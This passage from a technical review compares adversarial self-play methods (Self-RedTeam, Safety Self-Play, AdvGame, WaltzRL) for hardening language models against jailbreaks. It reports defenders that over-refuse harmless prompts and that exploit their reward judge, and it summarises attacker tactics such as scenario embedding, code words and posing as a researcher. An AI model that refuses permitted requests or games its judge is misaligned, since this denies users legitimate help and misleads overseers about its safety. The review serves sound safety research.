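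The seeds are 26,000 plain prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore sees equal numbers of plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain harmless requests and harmless requests made to look suspicious, so it can't decide whether to refuse based only on whether a prompt is disguised.

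### What each role earns

The judge in the main experiments is WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. The rewards for harm and refusal are zero-sum, but Liu and colleagues do not give their size. If each is worth 1 point, as in the earlier example, the rewards in the four main cases are as follows.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
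| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A defender can also respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or doing harm, such as by discussing how to prevent the crime in question. If the judge does not label this a refusal, the defender gets +1 for avoiding harm and −1 for not refusing, a total of 0. The rule therefore rewards a plain refusal more than a safe and possibly more useful answer.

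The table also shows that the attacker can earn 2 points from a harmful prompt but at best 0 from a harmless one. This gives it an incentive to turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts. If it did this regularly, the defender would see mostly harmful prompts and might learn to refuse too much. The faithfulness reward is meant to prevent this. The attacker gains a point if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses a point if not.

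Whether this is enough depends on the size of the faithfulness reward. If it is also worth 1 point, an attacker that keeps a harmless seed harmless and provokes a refusal earns 0 + 1 = 1. An attacker that turns the seed into a harmful prompt and gets a harmful answer earns 2 − 1 = 1. The faithfulness reward has to be larger than the others to make the faithful rewrite clearly better, unless the defender already resists most harmful prompts.

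The faithfulness reward also does not depend on whether the attack keeps the seed's topic. An attacker could replace a request about fraud with one about disinformation, and the judge would still label both the seed and the prompt harmful. The attacker's instructions include staying on topic, but the reward does not enforce this. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker rewarded only by a safety judge can score highly while drifting from the original request. To prevent this, it gives no reward unless the attack is similar enough in meaning to the seed.

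For harmless seeds, the attacker's instruction also doesn't match its reward. Under the instruction, the attacker wins if the response is harmful and loses if it is harmless. But the reward treats a refusal, which is a harmless response, as a good result for the attacker.

Both roles also earn a small reward for using the tags correctly and lose the same amount if they don't. This reward and the faithfulness reward are not part of the zero-sum game, which makes it less clear how the equilibrium theorem that Liu and colleagues prove applies.

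### Training one network on opposite rewards

Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, in which the advantage of a token starts from the reward for the whole output, minus a KL penalty:

raw advantage = reward − 0.01 × sum of log(probability under current model ÷ probability under original model)

The sum runs from that token to the end of the output. REINFORCE++ normally scales these values over the whole batch, but Self-RedTeam scales them separately for the attacker and the defender. Liu and colleagues say this is critical for a model that learns from opposite rewards, though they report no numbers for training without it.

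To see why it could matter, suppose that all prompts are harmful and the defender refuses 90% of them. Leaving aside the smaller reward terms and the KL penalty, the attacker gets −2 in 90% of cases and +2 in the rest, for a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A successful attack therefore has an advantage of (2 + 1.6) ÷ 1.2 = +3 and a failed one −0.33. For the defender, a refusal has an advantage of +0.33 and a harmful answer −3. Each of the rare successful attacks thus affects the training of both roles more than a failed one does.

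If the program pooled the two roles, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 2, so every failed attack would get −1 and every refusal +1. Training would strongly discourage nine tenths of the attacker's output, and a routine refusal would change the weights as much as a harmful answer.

The rewards also don't measure whether an answer is well written or complete. A model trained on the game alone became much worse at open-ended conversation, so Liu and colleagues mix in supervised training on 30,000 ordinary prompts. Before training starts, the model answers these prompts, then writes reasoning that could have led to each answer. Learning to reproduce these answers keeps the model close to its old conversational style while the game changes how it handles attacks.

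### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was "abliterated", meaning that most of its tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives percentages before and after training. The first two columns of results are attack success rates, and the next two are the shares of harmless prompts answered. The last is the win rate, adjusted for answer length, against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality.

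| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Disguised harmless prompts | XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
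| Llama 3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

All five models became much more resistant, and the four ordinary ones still answered nearly all harmless prompts. But almost half of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though its training seeds came from the same dataset. The abstract's claim of a reduction of "up to 95%" matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests from WildGuardTest. Llama already refused most of these before the training, which lowered the attack success rate from 6.3% to 0.3%.

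The HarmBench attacks in the table are also a fixed set, generated by its creators against 22 older models. Liu and colleagues therefore ran three attacks that adapt to the defender, though only on the Qwen models. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers. After training, PAIR succeeded about half as often against the smallest and largest models, and its success rate against the middle one fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. Its success rate fell from 55.5% to 33.6% on the middle model but only from 51.8% to 45.2% on the smallest.

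Training helped less against the multi-turn attack X-Teaming. The attack success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 76% to 66% for the largest. The test used 50 harmful requests, so the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement amounts to four requests and could easily be chance. The weak resistance is unsurprising because every training game consists of one prompt and one response. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and a co-author also worked on, has since extended self-play to several turns, with a separate set of trainable parameters for each role on top of a shared frozen model.

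After the training, the four ordinary models scored between 6 and 9 percentage points lower on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about things like length and formatting. AlpacaEval does not show this decline. Scores on tests of knowledge and science hardly changed, apart from a drop of about 3 points for Llama on graduate-level science questions.

### How much the learning attacker adds

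To see whether co-training is worthwhile, Liu and colleagues also trained the model only as a defender, on a fixed set of prompts. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, again in percent. "Supervised" means the run included the 30,000 ordinary examples.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks | Disguised harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
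| None | 86.4 | 27.8 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 33.4 |
| Defender only | 59.4 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 98.5 | 22.9 |
| Self-play | 31.8 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 94.0 | 20.7 |
| Self-play without reasoning | 37.3 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 95.2 | 31.7 |
| Defender only, supervised | 56.6 | 15.9 | 21.4 | 99.2 | 35.6 |
| Self-play, supervised | 48.9 | 16.1 | 22.2 | 97.9 | 34.9 |

Without the supervised examples, self-play produces a much safer defender than training on fixed prompts, but the defender becomes much worse at conversation. Adding the supervised examples fixes this but removes most of the safety advantage. On HarmBench and DAN, the finished 7-billion-parameter model does no better than one trained without an attacker.

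The pattern is similar for the other models. With supervised examples, self-play beats defender-only training for all five models on WildJailbreak, by 4.5 to 19 points, and on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest. On HarmBench it wins by 1.5 to 4 points for three models and loses by less than a point for two. On DAN it is slightly worse for every model except the abliterated one. The advantage is clearest on WildJailbreak, which supplied the seeds, and on WildGuardTest, the test set of the model that supplied the rewards. Liu and colleagues report that self-play is 17.33% safer on average for the 14-billion-parameter model, but that average doesn't show how much the results vary across benchmarks.

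The comparison may also favor self-play because the defender-only model apparently trained on no disguised requests. Liu and colleagues describe its data as static attacks, but their account of the dataset suggests that it consisted of the plain, unrewritten seeds. If so, any supply of disguised requests might have helped the model. Training it on the many disguised requests already in WildJailbreak, or against a frozen attacker, would make the comparison fairer, as it would for AdvEvo-MARL.

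Self-play took 47% longer than defender-only training for Llama and 44% longer for Qwen2.5-7B. This is about the expected increase, because half the seeds now produce an attack to learn from as well as a response, giving 50% more training examples. With supervised examples, self-play took 15% longer for Qwen and slightly less time for Llama, whose self-play run finished in three and a half hours on four H200 processors.

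### Variety among the attacks

The benefit of co-training is easier to see in the attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker kept succeeding, but its prompts became more and more alike, whatever seed it received. Many were variations on a disinformation campaign. Its faithfulness to the seeds fell to about 60%, and even the prompts counted as faithful could have drifted far from their seeds' topics, because the faithfulness reward ignores topic.

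Near the end of training, the team took about 250 prompts from each attacker and had GPT-4o assign each one to the closest of 35 known tactics. The attacker with a fixed opponent used one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed scenario, in 86.3% of its prompts. The self-play attacker used that tactic in 27.6% of its prompts. It put the request in milder terms in 29.8%, left the harm implicit in 24.4%, gave a moral justification in 10.7% and used code words in 6.7%.

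Liu and colleagues summarize this with an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. H is higher when the prompts are spread more evenly across tactics. Four equally common tactics would give H = 2 and an effective number of 4. Self-play has an entropy of 2.20 bits, or 4.6 effective tactics, compared with 0.90 bits and 1.9 effective tactics for the attacker with a fixed opponent.

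Perez and colleagues' attacker also settled on one strategy against a fixed target. In self-play, the opponent keeps changing, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a suite of past defender models.

Whether self-play teaches the model new kinds of attack is less clear. A standard measure of how varied the prompts are was only 4% higher after self-play than for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues also point to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Measured with the original model, the self-play attacks had a perplexity of 24.74, compared with a baseline of 8.62. The main text attributes that baseline to the attacker trained alone, but the detailed results show that it belongs to the untrained model. Clumsy writing can also raise perplexity. The evidence best supports the claim that a changing opponent keeps the attacker from losing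 variety it already had.

### Hidden reasoning and shared weights

Attacks were least varied when the model played without reasoning first. Reasoning also prevented severe over-refusal in Llama. Without it, the trained model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 85.2% when it reasoned and 93.6% when it also had supervised examples. XSTest did not reveal this problem, since the model without reasoning answered 98.5% of its questions.

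For the Qwen defenders, however, reasoning seems to have done more harm than good. The 7-billion-parameter model trained through self-play without reasoning or supervised examples resisted attacks better than the finished Self-RedTeam model on every dataset in the table above. It answered almost as many harmless prompts, scored only 3 points lower on AlpacaEval, and lost less than 2 points on IFEval. Wen and colleagues likewise found that forcing the reasoning format on a defender reduced its general ability, so in MAGIC only the attacker has to use it.

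Because the two roles share weights, a model that learns to refuse as defender may also start refusing as attacker. In samples taken during the second half of training, Llama declined to write the attack 25.3% of the time, while the Qwen models almost never did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing caution. The rate was only 7.2% for the abliterated version, which they take as a sign that training partly corrects the problem. But the abliterated model hardly refused anything before training, so its refusals more likely came from what it learned as defender. Llama's safety improved despite the refused attacks.

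### Other ways to harden a model

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with two defenses that work on a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations so that the model learns to stay safe despite the disturbance. Circuit breakers train the model to lose coherence when its activations resemble those that precede harmful output.

Latent adversarial training stopped more attacks than Self-RedTeam on nearly every test, but it also made the models answer far fewer harmless questions. On XSTest's harmless questions, Llama's answer rate fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Both models answered around 95% after Self-RedTeam training.

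Circuit breakers did better than the main text suggests. Liu and colleagues describe the method's effect as limited and cite Qwen, where it had almost no effect. On Llama, circuit breakers cut the success rate of DAN attacks from 54% to 5%, compared with 21.3% for Self-RedTeam. They also did better on HarmBench attacks (10.5% against 13.8%) and on conversation, and about as well on XSTest. Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak (19.2% against 31.2%). Circuit breakers may have failed on Qwen because the settings were designed for Llama, since the method depends on choosing the right layers. Self-RedTeam has the practical advantage that it worked on both model families with the same settings.

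### Has the model only learned to satisfy its judge?

WildGuard supplied the rewards and also scored most of the tests, so a defender could improve its results by learning which harmful answers WildGuard labels as harmless. Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that this did not happen.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different moderation model, Qwen3Guard, as judge and again used WildGuard for the tests. If the original gains came from exploiting WildGuard, a defender that had never trained on WildGuard's labels should do worse. The new defender did better than the original one on eight of eleven measures and equally well on one. The two measures on which it did worse both used harmless prompts, so it was a little more cautious. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from tricks that work only on WildGuard, but the test can't detect mistakes that both moderation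 models make.

Different safety judges can make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels for more than 6,000 answers to harmful requests. For some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

The same audit is also relevant to the second piece of evidence, the attacks scored by unrelated judges. GPT-4o judged X-Teaming, and the HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN. Every model tested improved against all three attacks. But in the audit, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, on a sample where guessing would score 50%.

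Those figures make the classifier look worse than it usually is. People labeled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals. The audit also did not include models with special safety training. A noisy judge can still detect a real improvement if training does not change the kind of mistakes the judge makes. The PAIR results, with large reductions at all three model sizes, are therefore the best evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. GPT-4o's verdicts add less evidence because the drop for the 7-billion-parameter model was so small.

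Their third and weakest argument is that the benchmarks XSTest, DAN, StrongREJECT and OR-Bench come with their own labels and need no moderation model. The labels show whether a prompt is harmful, but not whether the model refused it, which still has to be judged. Liu and colleagues' appendix describes sending the answers to a harmfulness or refusal classifier, using evaluation software from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's reports *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) use WildGuard to score XSTest, and *Tulu 3* also uses it for DAN. If Liu and colleagues kept that setup, these benchmarks rely on the same judge that was used to train the model. The paper also claims that Self-RedTeam improved on all of these benchmarks, but Llama's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

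None of this evidence comes from people reading the defender's answers. Having people check a few hundred answers from before and after training would address the worry more directly than using another automatic judge.

### Safety Self-Play: learning from past failures

In self-play, the defender practises only against the current attacker, so it may forget how to resist attacks that the attacker stopped using long ago. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording failures and returning to them.

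Their system, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model for both roles. A judge scores each response from 1, a proper refusal, to 5, full compliance with a harmful request. The rewards are:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) ÷ 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) ÷ 4

They always add up to 1. A response with a score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

Whenever a role earns less than 0.5, the program stores the case. For a failed attack it keeps the original request, and for a failed defense it keeps the jailbreak. It then chooses which cases to replay with the following formula:

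priority = (1 − latest reward) + √2 × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of stored cases, and n is how often the program has replayed this one. The first part favors cases the model handles badly, and the second favors cases the program has seldom replayed. With 80 cases, about the size at which the pools settled, a total failure replayed seven times scores 1 + 1.05 = 2.05. A milder failure with a reward of 0.25, never replayed, scores 0.75 + 2.96 = 3.71, so the program replays it first. The program updates a case's reward after each replay and deletes the case once the reward reaches 0.5.

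That threshold is oddly lenient. A defender earns 0.5 for a response that scores 3, but Wang and colleagues count a 3 as a successful attack when they test the model. The program therefore deletes some jailbreaks that still work by that definition.

The reported results are nevertheless strong. Six kinds of attack succeeded between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, but none succeeded more than 3% of the time against the trained model, and their average success rate was 2.0%. The average rose to 4.2% when the program picked stored cases at random, to 5.1% without replay, and to 6.2% with separate models for attacker and defender. The last figure supports sharing weights, at least in this system.

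These figures cannot be compared with those for Self-RedTeam. PAIR succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B in 80.4% of Wang and colleagues' tests but only 30.5% of Liu and colleagues', so the two teams must have run or judged the attack very differently.

Safety Self-Play also trains on 5,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so a defender that refused everything would get full reward. When Wang and colleagues tested for over-refusal, their Qwen model rejected 25.3% of safe prompts, fewer than with the four other defenses they compared. They give no figure for the original model, so readers cannot tell how much of this over-refusal came from training. After training, the model's score fell from 91.6% to 87.2% on school mathematics, from 84.8% to 78.0% on a programming test and from 79.5% to 72.6% on a broad test of knowledge.

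The trained attacker also worked on models it had not been trained against. It succeeded on 59% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, about the same as Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with an explicit reward for variety. Its prompts were as varied as Jailbreak-R1's by Wang and colleagues' measure, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a changing opponent can keep an attacker from repeating itself.

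## AdvGame: separate models with different goals

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, and makes the core of the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, ICML 2026), by a team largely from Meta, argues against both choices. Its method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models whose goals conflict but are not exact opposites.

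### The dispute over shared weights

Paulus and colleagues argue that when both roles update the same weights, training for one goal interferes with the other. Practice at writing harmful prompts may make the defender more willing to cause harm, and practice at refusing may make the attacker refuse. Something like the second effect appeared in Self-RedTeam, where Llama refused to write a quarter of its attacks late in training. Separate models also let the attacker and defender start from different weights. For Llama, AdvGame pairs an ordinary defender with an abliterated attacker, because the ordinary model refuses to write attacks.

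The AdvGame paper also claims that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This is true in a narrow sense, since anyone can get a trained Self-RedTeam model to write jailbreaks by giving it the attacker's instruction. But the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B already writes them, which is why AdvGame can use it as an attacker, so self-play strengthens an ability the model already had. This doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to grant other harmful requests, and attacks on Self-RedTeam models succeeded less often after training.

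In self-play, Liu and colleagues handle the opposite rewards by normalizing the advantages separately for each role, but both roles still change the same weights. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, accept that sharing weights improves stability and performance, but argue that it restricts which equilibria self-play can reach. They compromise by freezing a common base model and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each role. As *Reflections and Fragments* explains, this stops the two roles' updates from interfering with each other, although each role still influences the other through the text it produces.

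The most direct evidence favors sharing one model between attacker and defender. When Wang and colleagues split Safety Self-Play's shared model in two, the average success rate of six attacks rose on all four models they tested, for example from 2.1% to 5.9% on Llama 3 and from 5.3% to 8.0% on Mistral. But they trained only on harmful requests and give no over-refusal figures for the split version, so the shared model may have done better partly by refusing more. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains an attacker, a defender and a judge as separate models, predicts that training one model to attack would weaken its own safety, but does not test this.

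A fair test would compare shared and separate weights using the same algorithm, seeds, judge, rewards and amount of training. It would measure over-refusal as well as ASR, and check what the trained defenders do when given the attacker's instruction. Paulus and colleagues do not report such a test, and every version of AdvGame in their paper uses separate models.

### Why gibberish can count as a win

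In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's, so the attacker gains from any bad answer, including a useless one. AdvGame's judge checks whether the defender complies with harmless requests and deflects harmful ones by giving a safe answer on a nearby subject. Gibberish does neither, so with zero-sum rewards the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. The attacker would then have little reason to disguise harmful requests so that the defender answers them.

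This objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge labels harm and refusal but not quality. If each label is worth 1 point and the judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, an attacker would score 0 for getting gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt. That is better than the −2 for a refusal but worse than the +2 for a harmful answer. If the prompt is harmless, gibberish would score the attacker −2, the same as a good answer. Paulus and colleagues do not report training a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so it is unclear how often an attacker would learn to elicit gibberish.

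AdvGame avoids the problem by swapping the two goals for the attacker.

| Seed | The defender should produce | The attacker should provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

The attacker now has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning always loses to a faithful one. AdvGame's judge checks whether the rewrite keeps the seed's intent, whereas Self-RedTeam checks only that the two are both harmful or both harmless. The judge also compares the defender's answers against the seed, so an attack that changes the topic gains little even if it passes the faithfulness check.

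The scoring guide for deflection gives a flat refusal 3 to 5 out of 10, and a constructive reply that redirects the user or offers related safe knowledge 8 to 10. In one example from the paper, the attacker posed as a researcher and asked for patients' medical records. The trained defender declined to supply them and explained how to seek approval from an ethics board.

### Learning from comparisons

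A judge that scores answers one at a time may score more leniently on one topic than on another, and there is no correct score to check it against. A model can also learn to exploit whatever earns high scores. Paulus and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. AdvGame therefore shows the judge two answers together and trains only on which one it prefers.

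Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) turns these choices into updates without computing an advantage. It assumes that each answer y has a hidden quality R(y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference in quality:

P(y beats y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′))

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 1/2 when z = 0, so two equally good answers each win half the time.

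The next step uses the KL penalty to replace R with something measurable. Suppose a model maximizes quality minus β times the KL penalty. The best possible policy, π\*, then gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(R(y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_ref is the original model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is impossible to compute in practice because it covers every possible answer. But taking logarithms and subtracting the formula for one answer from the formula for another cancels it, which leaves the difference in quality expressed through the models' probabilities. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π\* gives the loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

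loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x))])

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the original, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. AdvGame uses β = 0.1. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the bracket is log 100 = 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

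The attacker's loss has the same form, with attacks replacing answers and the seed replacing the prompt. The defender isn't given the seed or its label, so it must choose whether to comply or deflect based on the attack alone.

### One round with two attacks

Suppose the seed is a request for help with a fraud. The attacker writes two versions, A and B, and the judge rates both as faithful. The defender answers each attack twice, and the judge makes three comparisons.

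| Answers compared | Judge looks for | Outcome | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Deflection | A1 explains how to spot the fraud; A2 flatly refuses. A1 wins. | Defender: A1 over A2, in reply to A |
| B1 and B2 | Deflection | B1 reveals a few details; B2 gives full instructions. B1 wins. | Defender: B1 over B2, in reply to B |
| A1 and B1 | Compliance | B1 reveals more than A1. B1 wins. | Attacker: B over A, for this seed |

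The second comparison shows a weakness of learning from preferences. B1 is still unsafe, but the defender learns to favor it because B2 is worse. The defender can learn to favor a better answer to B only once it starts producing one.

The attacker's comparison uses the defender's better answer to each attack, so the attacker learns against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this made the final defender slightly better.

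If B had changed the seed's meaning, the defender would not have answered B. A would have won automatically, and the round would have produced one pair for each model. If both attacks had changed the seed's meaning, the round would have produced no pairs. With a harmless seed, the judge would have looked for compliance in the first two comparisons and deflection in the third.

After each batch of seeds, the program updates the attacker and defender in the same step. The attacks and answers come from slowly averaged copies of the two models, which smooth out sudden changes. Each copy follows the rule

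new copy = (1 − γ) × old copy + γ × current model

Paulus and colleagues set γ, which they call the decay rate, to 0.95. A decay rate of 0.95 usually means that the copy keeps 95% of its old weights at each step, so it takes about 14 steps to absorb half of a lasting change. The formula as written would instead make each copy almost identical to the current model, but the usual meaning fits better with the large effect of removing the copies, described below. When training ends, the copies become the finished attacker and defender.

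### Results on Qwen and Llama

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. The preferences came from larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen for the Qwen runs. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, was the judge for the fixed safety benchmarks. For comparison with AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues used the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had released and trained a Llama model with Self-RedTeam's code.

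All figures in the table are percentages. Lower is better for attacks, and higher for the other tests. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure conversational quality, and IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
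| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP, adaptive | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG, adaptive | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
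| XSTest harmless prompts answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |

AdvGame made Qwen much harder to jailbreak, cutting PAIR's success rate from 45% to 7.2%. The model still answered most disguised harmless prompts and did better on Arena-Hard. It defended similarly well against TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites. Both attacks adapt their prompts to the defender, so the gains go beyond familiarity with the fixed WildJailbreak prompts.

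The exception is GCG, which uses the defender's own weights to search for attack text and often produces unreadable strings. It succeeded about as often against AdvGame as against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues deliberately train on readable attacks, so the defender's training includes few strings like GCG's.

Llama's results are less convincing. After training, it failed to answer 30% of the disguised harmless prompts, although its XSTest score improved. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write enough harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Training the Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would test this, and is possible because the models have separate weights, but Paulus and colleagues do not report trying it. DAN attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 1% and 0% for models in the same paper hardened with circuit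 breakers and latent adversarial training. However, those models scored only about half as well as AdvGame on Arena-Hard and started from the slightly older Llama 3.

The comparison with Self-RedTeam is uneven. The retrained Llama model answered 72.8% of the disguised harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues' model answered 93.6% in their own tests. The two tests used different judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the retrained model was a weak example of the method. AdvGame also used far more computing power. Its runs used 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours (768 processor-hours), while Self-RedTeam's typically took 8 to 16.

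The trained AdvGame attacker can also test other models. With ten tries per HarmBench request, the Qwen attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen, more than PAIR or TAP. The Llama attacker succeeded on 34.4% against the original Llama, less than all three established methods.

### What accounts for the improvement

Paulus and colleagues changed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen to find out which ones mattered. The first three columns of results are attack success rates.

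| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaged copies | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, separate scores, no averaged copies | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| GRPO, separate scores, averaged copies | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 | 56.4 |

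In the second row, the attacker keeps writing new prompts but does not learn which ones succeed. The work on AdvEvo-MARL and Self-RedTeam lacks this experiment. Training against this attacker lowered the WildJailbreak rate from the original model's 69.6% to 16.6%. A learning attacker lowered it further, to 8.5%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of the improvement on these fixed tests therefore doesn't depend on co-training. The paper doesn't test the version with the non-learning attacker against PAIR or TAP, where a learning attacker might help more.

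Pairwise judging had a larger effect. When the judge scored each answer separately, the defender became less safe and less useful, even though it earned higher rewards during training. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the defender had learned to exploit the judge. They suspect the same happened with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which gave higher rewards than the 32-billion-parameter one.

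AdvGame also reports that DPO trained more stably than GRPO and produced safer defenders. But in the main comparison, the DPO judge compared pairs of answers, while the GRPO judge scored each answer separately. When both used separate scores, GRPO did better on WildJailbreak, DPO did better on DAN, and they were almost equal on HarmBench. Much of DPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from the judge. Giving GRPO a pairwise judge also made its defender safer, though less useful.

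DPO needed the averaged copies, but using them with GRPO was harmful. DPO can learn from answers written by a slightly different model, whereas GRPO relies on answers from the current one. On Llama, GRPO reduced the WildJailbreak rate to 1.5%, but the model answered only 45.6% of the disguised harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues say that better settings might improve GRPO, and Bullwinkel and colleagues later used it for stable co-training.

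The GRPO version of AdvGame is also the closest to Self-RedTeam. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded 15.0% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. HarmBench's fixed attacks had similar success rates against the two, at 14.9% and 16.8%, but plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded more often against AdvGame, at 8.4% compared with 3.8%. These results offer some support for separate weights and swapped goals, but the two systems also differ in their judges and amount of training.

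### WaltzRL: training two agents to cooperate

Making the goals less directly opposed still leaves an adversary in training. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the adversary. Its system, WaltzRL, has a conversation agent that answers the user and a feedback agent that reviews the answer. If the feedback agent flags the answer as unsafe or as a needless refusal, it suggests changes and the conversation agent revises the answer. Both agents start from Llama 3.1 8B but have separate weights, and both remain in use after training.

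The conversation agent earns 1 point for an answer that is safe and does not over-refuse, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the change in that score:

improvement reward = score after feedback − score before feedback

The reward is 1 for turning an unsafe answer into a good one and -1 for spoiling a good answer. The feedback agent gets this reward only if it also labeled the original answer correctly. Without that condition, its labels became less accurate during training.

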